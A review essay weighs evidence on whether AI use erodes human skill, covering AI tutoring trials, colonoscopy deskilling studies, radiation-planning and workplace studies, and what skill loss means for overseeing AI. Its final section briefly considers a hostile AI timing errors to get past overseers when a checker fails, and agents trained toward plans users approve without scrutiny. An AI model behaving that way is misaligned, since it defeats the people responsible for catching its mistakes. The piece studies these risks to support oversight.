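KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a trial with fewer than 200 students in an introductory physics course in autumn 2023. Each student learned one topic in class and another from an AI tutor in their dorm room, in random order. Short tests before and after each session showed that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

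The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students solved problems together while the lecturer gave feedback. Gregory Kestin, who taught the course and developed the tutor, gave the AI the same activities, his class notes, and the correct solutions. He told it to be brief, to reveal one step at a time, and to encourage students to try each step before it explained.

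Those rules resemble the ones in Turkey, where the tutor only avoided a loss. But the Turkish students had already had the lesson from a teacher and used the AI to practise, whereas the Harvard tutor gave the lesson. Kestin has said the tutor shows promise as a homework aid for basic problems but not for advanced ones. The Harvard students also used it at fixed times, supervised over Zoom, so the trial didn't measure how much they would learn if they had to open it themselves. They took the tests straight after each session.

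In 2025, Google and the learning platform Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). When pupils got the first question on a mathematics topic wrong, they received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM's questions guided pupils towards finding their own mistakes, and a human tutor checked every message before pupils saw it.

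When pupils tried the same question again, 93% succeeded after LearnLM, 91% after a human tutor and 65% after a written hint. The first question on the next topic, which pupils answered without help, is a better test. On that question, 66% succeeded after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after a written hint. LearnLM's lead over written hints shrank from 28 percentage points on the repeated question to 10 on the new topic. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the new topic is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to +12.4.

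These results come from a model and a human working together. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with trivial changes or none. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had run out of patience. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave while the model proposed to dig deeper. Withholding answers doesn't help a pupil who has stopped listening. Every group in the trial also received some help, so the trial compares kinds of teaching and can't show what pupils would have learned by struggling alone.

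AI can also leave the whole task to the learner and comment on her attempt. Fan cites a 2026 trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect. Fan also cites a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), in which 329 students got different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students told what to change had almost three times the odds of revising their work, compared with students who got only prompts to reflect. Novices often didn't know what to do with those prompts. Revising isn't the same as learning, but students are unlikely to benefit from a hint they don't act on.

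### One week later and 45 days later

Someone can do well on a test five minutes after a lesson and remember little of it a month later. Two trials tested learners after a longer delay, and they reached opposite results with ordinary chatbots.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could use only ordinary resources such as websites. Supervisors in the room watched for cheating. Everyone then took a short test without AI.

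Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than students without it, who averaged 56%. A week later, when nobody had AI, the first group still scored 3.9 points higher than the second, which averaged 50%, and wrote essays that were better by 0.24 standard deviations. In the first session, the students with AI had spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

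The chatbot in this trial had no instructions to hold back answers. About 30% of the students with access didn't use AI at all, and those who did mostly asked it to explain things. Contractor and Reyes classify 61% of users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work, and most of the rest as doing both. Students who had it do the work handed in better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they worked without AI. However, that 9% is probably fewer than ten people, and they chose to use it that way.

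Barcaui (*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, 2025) gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI, either with ChatGPT or without any AI. Forty-five days later, he gave them a surprise test of 20 questions. Students who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right, compared with 68.5% for those who had not.

The students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on the work, and the others spent 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap between the groups fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so study time seems to account for about 40% of it. The shorter study time was still an effect of using AI, because the students were free to stop when their talk was ready.

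There are several reasons not to lean too hard on this trial:

- Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though about equally many came from each group.
- Barcaui didn't check whether the students without ChatGPT really avoided AI, so the true effect could be larger.
- Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so much of it was about material that she had at best heard in a classmate's talk.
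- Nobody took a knowledge test straight after the talks. Barcaui concludes that students with ChatGPT forgot faster, but his forgetting curves simply assume that both groups started at 100%. The students with ChatGPT may have learned less in the first place and then forgotten at the same rate.

### What separates gains from losses

| Trial | What the AI did | Comparison | Test without AI | Effect of AI |
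|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Gave answers on request | Books and notes | Same session | −5 points |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Gave hints | Books and notes | Same session | No clear change |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Gave answers or hints on request | Working alone | Straight after | −6 points |
| Harvard physics | Taught new material in steps | Active-learning class | Straight after | More than twice the learning |
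| LearnLM | Asked guiding questions, with human checks | Written hints | Next topic | +10 points |
| Contractor and Reyes | Whatever students asked | Study without AI, same time limit | Straight after, and one week later | +7 points, then +4 |
| Barcaui | Whatever students asked | Study without AI, no time limit | 45 days later | −11 points |

The Turkish trial is the best evidence for giving hints rather than answers, because it randomised the kind of help and kept the model the same. But Contractor and Reyes found a gain with a chatbot that would write a whole essay on request, so access to answers doesn't always do harm.

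The effect on learning may depend on which part of the task the AI takes over. In the mathematics classes, students could have the AI solve problems, which was the skill the exam measured. In the essay trial, the tests measured knowledge of the topic, which students could still learn by reading and asking questions while the AI did some of the writing. This explanation fits most of the trials, including the one in which programmers did worst on debugging after an AI had spared them most of the errors. But it is an interpretation after the fact. Fan observes that some trials have randomised the kind of help people get, but none has randomised how much of the thinking they do themselves.

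How students use the time they save also matters. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit, and the groups spent about equally long on learning, so students who wrote faster had more time to read. Barcaui's students could stop early, and they did. His design is more realistic in that respect, because schools rarely control how long students spend on homework.

Rewards may also have played a part. The Turkish students earned marks for their practice answers, so copying earned them marks right away. Contractor and Reyes told students at the start that their main task was to learn, that tests would follow, and that their performance would affect their pay. Expecting a test gave these students a reason to ask for an explanation instead of an essay.

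Both gains and losses appear in tests given straight after the lesson and in tests given after a delay, so timing doesn't explain why some trials found gains and others found losses. Timing does affect the size of the gain or loss. The gain that Contractor and Reyes measured shrank by almost half in a week, and nobody knows how much of the Harvard or LearnLM gains would have lasted that long.

Pooling many studies hasn't settled these questions. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that effects didn't differ significantly by the length of the study, the type of task or the version of the model. But small studies often miss real differences. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough statistical power. Fan also cites a meta-analysis of mathematics education that found a moderate average benefit, but with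 signs that studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished.

Outside trials, students decide for themselves when to use AI and when to stop studying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) tracks millions of interactions by students on a commercial mathematics platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with problems that aren't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily do. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on later supervised tests. Because these students weren't assigned to use AI and the records can't show who did, other changes over the same years could have contributed. But a general decline in ability would have lowered the unsupervised scores too.

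## Doctors and office workers after AI arrives

Experienced workers, unlike students and beginners, have skills to lose. The best-known study of whether AI erodes such skills covers 19 Polish doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because higher rates are linked to better cancer prevention. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

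*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was installed with those done without it in the three months after.

| Procedures without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of procedures | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
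| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Procedures that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, which can make this comparison look stronger than it is. The trial randomly assigned procedures to take place with or without AI according to their date, so it is reasonable to compare AI days with non-AI days in the same months. Doctors found growths in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the trial did not randomise when AI arrived. All the doctors worked without it in the autumn and had it on some days in the winter, so anything else that changed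 in between could also have lowered the rate.

The 25.3% is awkward for the deskilling explanation. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients than before they had it. Perhaps they had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it. Or perhaps the winter patients simply had fewer growths to find. (This difference could be due to chance too.)

### What the critics said

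The patients changed after AI arrived, which Zhou (2025) calls a major concern in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so the first change would raise the number of adenomas and the second would lower it. The statistical adjustment covered both sex and age, but it only divided age into under 60 and 60 or over. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

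Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. That is possible, but the study left out screening procedures, so the rise doesn't mean the doctors' total workload grew as much. The waiting lists may matter more, because the people on them could differ from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture.

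Zhou also finds it unclear how patients were selected. Budzyń and colleagues say they included all eligible procedures, yet each of the four centres contributed between 197 and 201 procedures from before AI was introduced, a strangely even split.

The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. If doctors were hurrying, their ability to spot adenomas may not have declined. They could have hurried because their schedules were fuller or because AI had made them less careful.

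With only 19 doctors, a few people can also have a large effect on the result. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had held steady, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to come down by themselves. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but not why they fell at all four.

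The weakest objection concerns the secondary outcomes. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report the criticism that adenomas per procedure and advanced adenomas did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But adenomas per procedure fell by about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall only just missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the data do not rule out a fall of almost half. Large growths are also easier to see, so a less attentive doctor would probably miss small ones first.

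### Lost skill or lost attention?

Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues make a similar argument to rule out ordinary drift over time, saying that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period. But if so, lost skill is also an unlikely explanation for the fall. They guess that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was on.

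On this reading, the doctors' unassisted performance fell, but their skill stayed largely intact. They would then resemble Ruth, who approved code without looking, more than Lena, who couldn't have found the fault. Although patients whose growths were missed would be no better off, this would be better news because attention can presumably recover faster than skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, interpret its results more optimistically. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and redirect their attention, for example to exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and write that the Polish study shows it already happening. The study doesn't show this, because the researchers did not measure how thoroughly the doctors exposed the bowel.

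In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They agreed that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which are flatter, harder to spot and not counted in their detection rate. They also raised a problem for earlier trials that had found a benefit from AI. If using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, comparing days with and without AI will exaggerate how much it helps. In the Polish data, AI seems to add about three percentage points to the detection rate, but the rate without AI had already dropped by six.

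### Norway and Japan

The main follow-up so far, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
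|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Six of the 13 doctors ended up with lower rates than at the start and five with higher ones, which is about what one would expect if using AI had no lasting effect.

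This study is larger than the Polish one, with 5,013 procedures, but it is still a fairly weak test. The experienced doctors didn't find more polyps with AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. Their result is compatible with a final rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. A doctor who had begun to overlook very small growths also would not have scored any lower.

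Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors who no longer had AI at all, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect might therefore be real but temporary. Yuichi Mori, an author of both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm it.

A three-year Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. As in Poland, the doctors used AI for only some procedures, but their detection without it did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests from this that deskilling may matter less when exposure to AI is continuous. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues (2026) say they found no evidence of deskilling in their study, and that the doctors with high detection rates may even have learned from the AI. The doctors could also have improved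 for other reasons over three years. Okumura and colleagues think the studies so far differ too much in length, patients and method for a definite conclusion.

### What a trial would have to measure

None of these studies compares doctors who have used AI with doctors who, at the same moment, have never used it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give that comparison a name, the skilling effect, and an exact definition. Let $Y_{it}$ be the outcome of the decision that doctor $i$ makes at time $t$. With $N$ doctors, the skilling effect is

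$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,Y_{it}(\text{AI until } t,\ \text{none at } t) - Y_{it}(\text{never any AI})\,\Big].$$

Both terms describe decisions people make without AI. A negative value means they decide worse than if they had never had AI, and a positive value means they have learned something from it.

This can differ from a before-and-after comparison. Suppose doctors find growths in 29% of patients in the autumn. In March, doctors who have just lost access to AI find them in 24%, and doctors who never had it find them in 25%. The before-and-after fall is five points, but the skilling effect is one point. The other four come from whatever else changed over the winter.

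The same doctor can't be observed both with and without a history of using AI, so a trial has to estimate the two outcomes from different people. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at staggered times. At each point, researchers compare people who have just lost AI with those who have not yet had it, so an event such as a suspended screening programme would affect both groups.

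Such a trial needs many doctors. Five time periods produce ten different schedules, so 20 doctors would average two per schedule. The definition also doesn't separate lost skill from lost attention, because it concerns the first decision after AI is removed. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several weeks without AI. A gap that closed within days would suggest a lapse of attention, while one that lasted for months would look more like deskilling.

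Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

### "My intuition is rusting"

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year studying how 42 people experienced the change at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. They included radiation oncologists, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out how to direct the radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud as they worked.

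Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after some months a senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

The study's most solid evidence supports the second link in the chain, that people practise less. The researchers watched a dosimetrist who would normally have drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. She agreed that she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering. This is better evidence for the second link than almost anything in the colonoscopy studies.

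The evidence for lost skill is much weaker. In one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and they succeeded but took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this exercise informal, report no times, and had no comparison group. The rest of the evidence is participants' own reports of skill loss, which the workshops may have influenced. After one discussion of fading instincts, participants recalled near-misses they had never connected with skill loss. They may have recognised a real pattern or fitted old memories to a new idea. The researchers also changed the software during the year, adding a display of which colleague had decided what and why, so even a measured decline would have been hard to attribute to AI alone.

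Some staff acted before better evidence was available. One made at least one plan a week without AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which the team guessed the AI's plan before seeing it, and the winner got a free coffee. The bet would have produced a record of how well people could predict a plan, which most workplaces lack.

### Lawyers, call centres and programming contests

A few studies have tested how well office workers perform without their AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with practising patent lawyers. AI improved the documents they drafted with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced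 it for others. The experiment found no deskilling on average, and it is better evidence about cause than either the colonoscopy study or the cancer specialists' reports because it had a randomised control group and tested people without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that when call-centre workers lost access to their AI assistant during outages, they still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have picked up phrases from the assistant, as people do from a good colleague. The outages were unplanned, which makes the comparison more convincing, but speed is only one part of the skill.

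Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows 10,419 competitive programmers on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some also reached the finals of supervised international contests that ban AI. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in people's practice, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick debugging retries.

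Among users who had not reached those finals, those who showed this pattern more strongly gained less on their contest rating after ChatGPT's release. Each additional standard deviation was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the finals, the link was smaller and not statistically significant. Among university finalists who had started since AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern tended to be on teams that scored higher without AI (p = 0.055).

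Yao thinks qualifying rounds without AI let through people who use it to practise and keep out people who use it to avoid practising. The data fit this explanation but don't show who used AI in which way. A programmer who solves a problem at the first attempt may have had help from AI or may have become good. The Codeforces rating is an imperfect measure of unaided skill because nobody supervises its contests. It is also relative, so it wouldn't change if everyone got worse together. Yao therefore measured skill, at least in the supervised finals, but had to infer AI use and can't establish cause. An effect of 6% would also be small compared with the losses in some of the short trials with learners.

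### Surveys of critical thinking

Two much-cited surveys from 2025 are even weaker evidence. In one, Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey asked about effort on particular tasks and did not test what anyone could do without AI. Some of the reduced effort may have been sensible, since people probably trust AI most on tasks where it rarely makes mistakes.

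Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link, which was strongest among the youngest users. These scores are closer to a measure of skill than reports of effort are, but they rest at least partly on people's descriptions of their own thinking. Because nobody was assigned to use AI, the study can't tell whether heavy use weakens critical thinking or people who like thinking things through use AI less. The offloading result doesn't settle which came first.

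Margondai and colleagues compare these surveys with research on older technology. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A review of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That link has the same weakness as Gerlich's finding, since people in cognitive decline may stop using computers. The calculator evidence is stronger, but a student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, while a chatbot can take over that decision too.

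## Whether less skill means weaker oversight

The final claim in the argument is that people who lose skill, or never gain it, become worse at overseeing AI. Most studies so far have measured how well people do a task without AI, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes. Gan and Gan looked at evidence from medicine, aviation and nuclear power and found none that isolates whether a change in practice affects how well people later detect errors on their own.

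In an experiment that Margondai and colleagues cite, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Even experienced radiologists became less accurate, though their accuracy fell less. So skill seems to give limited protection against a misleading AI. However, the experiment compared people with different amounts of experience, so it can't show what happens when one person's skill declines.

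### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan's model is about verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. A reviewer has three sources of evidence: what anyone could see without special training, her own trained skill $K$, and the output of the checker, $G$. In their illustration these simply add up:

$$d'^2 = 0.25 + K + G.$$

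Here $d'$ is a standard measure of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work, where 0 means guessing. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, the share of errors they catch is $\Phi(d' - 1.645)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

Each extra unit of evidence helps less than the one before. Suppose a team's skill is 2.46. With no checker, one more unit of skill would raise the share of errors it catches by 11 percentage points. With a weak checker ($G = 2.25$) the gain is 7 points, and with an excellent one ($G = 16$) it is 0.1 points. A company with an excellent checker therefore gets almost nothing in return for paying for training, as long as the checker works.

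Gan and Gan calculate what an organisation would do if it bore all the harm itself and wanted to minimise the combined cost of training and missed errors.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
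| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps no routine work for practice. When the checker first fails, the organisation's reviewers catch 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that people without special training would catch.

The organisation isn't making a mistake. Over a long period that includes the failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. Rejecting the better checker to protect people's skill would let more errors through.

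The average is misleading if errors cluster when the checker fails. For example, a software update might break the checker and introduce faults at the same time. Gan and Gan also consider a hostile AI system that chooses when to try to get an error past its overseers. It would choose the start of an interruption, when people miss 78.5% of errors. The model doesn't cover such an AI, which could also choose a kind of error that nobody had trained to catch.

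The result depends on the assumption that human skill and the checker can replace each other. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, because only an expert can interpret their output. In Singh and colleagues' model, where skill matters only when the AI fails, a more capable AI doesn't by itself make skill less valuable. The right assumption will vary by task. The percentages in the table come from a simulation.

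### Why training after the failure comes too late

An organisation might plan to retrain its people once the checker fails. Suppose it needs a verification capacity of 1 to meet its standard, loses 10% of its capacity each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, so it falls below the standard almost immediately. To get through all four periods, it has to start with

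$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372.$$

It therefore needs 37% more capacity on the day the checker fails than the standard requires. If training took eight periods, it would need about 2.09 times the standard.

The calculation assumes that people don't regain skill by working without the checker, that no trainees or outside experts arrive in the meantime, and that the work can't wait. The clinic software company could probably stop releasing updates for a week, and then it would need little reserve. A hospital or a power grid is less able to delay its work. Reviewers can also become stricter. If those who had the best checker reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the interruption instead of 21.5%.

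Gan and Gan propose that organisations measure this by planting known errors in already verified work. The organisation would test how well reviewers find the errors with and without the checker, and how well the checker finds them alone. It would also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect. If reviewers using the checker do worse than they should by combining their own judgment with the checker's, they may be deferring to it, as Omar did.

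Such tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of $d'^2$ is about 0.8, roughly twice the loss of about 0.37 that the middle organisation in the illustration would suffer in one period without practice. Gan and Gan suggest introducing the checker to teams in random order and regularly testing everyone without it, to find out whether it causes a decline. Randomly giving some teams extra training would then show whether practice prevents the loss.

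### When tired approvals train the AI

The model assumes that people make full use of their skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is unlikely when people work with AI agents, because the same person is both user and overseer. She wants the task finished, but she is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. The agent keeps asking her for permission to run a command or change a file, and after a while she stops paying close attention to what she approves, a problem known as approval fatigue.

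Her approvals may also shape the next version of the agent. Developers often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object, and they train models on human feedback. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and developers count that approval as a success, training will favour plans that people approve quickly, even if developers don't intend it. Such plans might have confident summaries and few awkward details, which makes them harder to scrutinise, so users approve even more of them without much thought.

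Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility. They support one part of it with research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily. But a full test would have to follow an agent through several rounds of training and show that it became harder to oversee because its users were tired. Developers could reduce the risk by checking a sample of approvals against an independent review before training on them. They could also replace human ratings with another AI's, but Mitchell and colleagues object that people would then have even less chance to correct the system.

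### Do people check less when the AI is better?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), AI users describe skimming summaries and approving commands they haven't examined. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and judged whether the applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and were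 less accurate on a score that combined their decisions with their confidence.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the same results differently. He calculates from Dell'Acqua's estimates that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, so the two AI groups were about equally accurate on the decision itself. But the better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, so recruiters would have done best by following it every time. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because it was barely significant and the two AIs were described to recruiters in different words. He is more confident in the result about time and effort.

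The effect came from experienced recruiters. They did better than inexperienced recruiters with the AI that was 75% accurate and worse with the more accurate AIs, because they tended to rely more on their own judgement. More experience therefore doesn't always make someone a better overseer. It helps if they overrule the AI in the right cases, which many of these recruiters didn't do.

The experiment lasted about an hour, so it is evidence about effort, not lost skill. Checking less can also be sensible when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this with an AI model as the reviewer. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the reviewer was told that the rate was 3%, although it was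 really 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. Yet it corrected the wrong figure every time a lookup exposed one. An AI following set time values is weak evidence about people, but the test shows how a fully capable reviewer can miss errors simply because it underestimates how common they are.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon that paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a company pays reviewers a bonus for each error they find. If the AI improves from one error in 20 pieces of work to one in 200, the bonus has to be ten times as large to keep the expected pay per check the same. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the bonus would have to be larger still.

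### People and AI compared with the better of the two

The recruiters' result is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

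The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the start. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers tried the same set-up on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
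| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a person whose skill drops below the AI's may go from improving its decisions to making them worse. This is some of the best evidence that less skill means weaker oversight, but it is indirect, because it compares different tasks and people, and none of the experiments followed anyone who was losing skill. A person can also fall behind the AI without losing any skill, if the AI improves.

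Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers call this finding exploratory.

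Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These averages mostly count all errors equally, so they don't show that people should stop overseeing AI wherever it outperforms them. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, and experiments on hotel reviews don't test whether she would.

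### When checking is easier than doing

One argument against the last link is that checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) gives examples from university mathematics. A student who could never have solved a differential equation can substitute the AI's solution into it and see whether both sides agree. Similarly, anyone at the clinic software company could run a test that sends two booking requests at the same instant, so a programmer who had forgotten how to write the booking system might still be able to tell whether it works.

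AI can also help people with oversight. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which AI models debated in front of judges who had less information than the models. The judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. Margondai and colleagues also cite Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model alone.

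Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A person can rely on a checked proof without being able to follow or write it. If more work came with proofs or thorough automatic tests, people could lose a great deal of skill without letting more errors through.

This argument is right about a lot of work, but somebody still has to know what to check. Lena could easily have run a test for the hole that exposed patients' records, but she wouldn't have thought to write one. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who learned with AI also fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need here.

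A proof assistant has a similar limit. It confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what she intended. Margondai and colleagues note that experts had to translate the problems into formal language before two Google DeepMind systems could earn a silver-level score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI could do the translation, but somebody would then have to check it.

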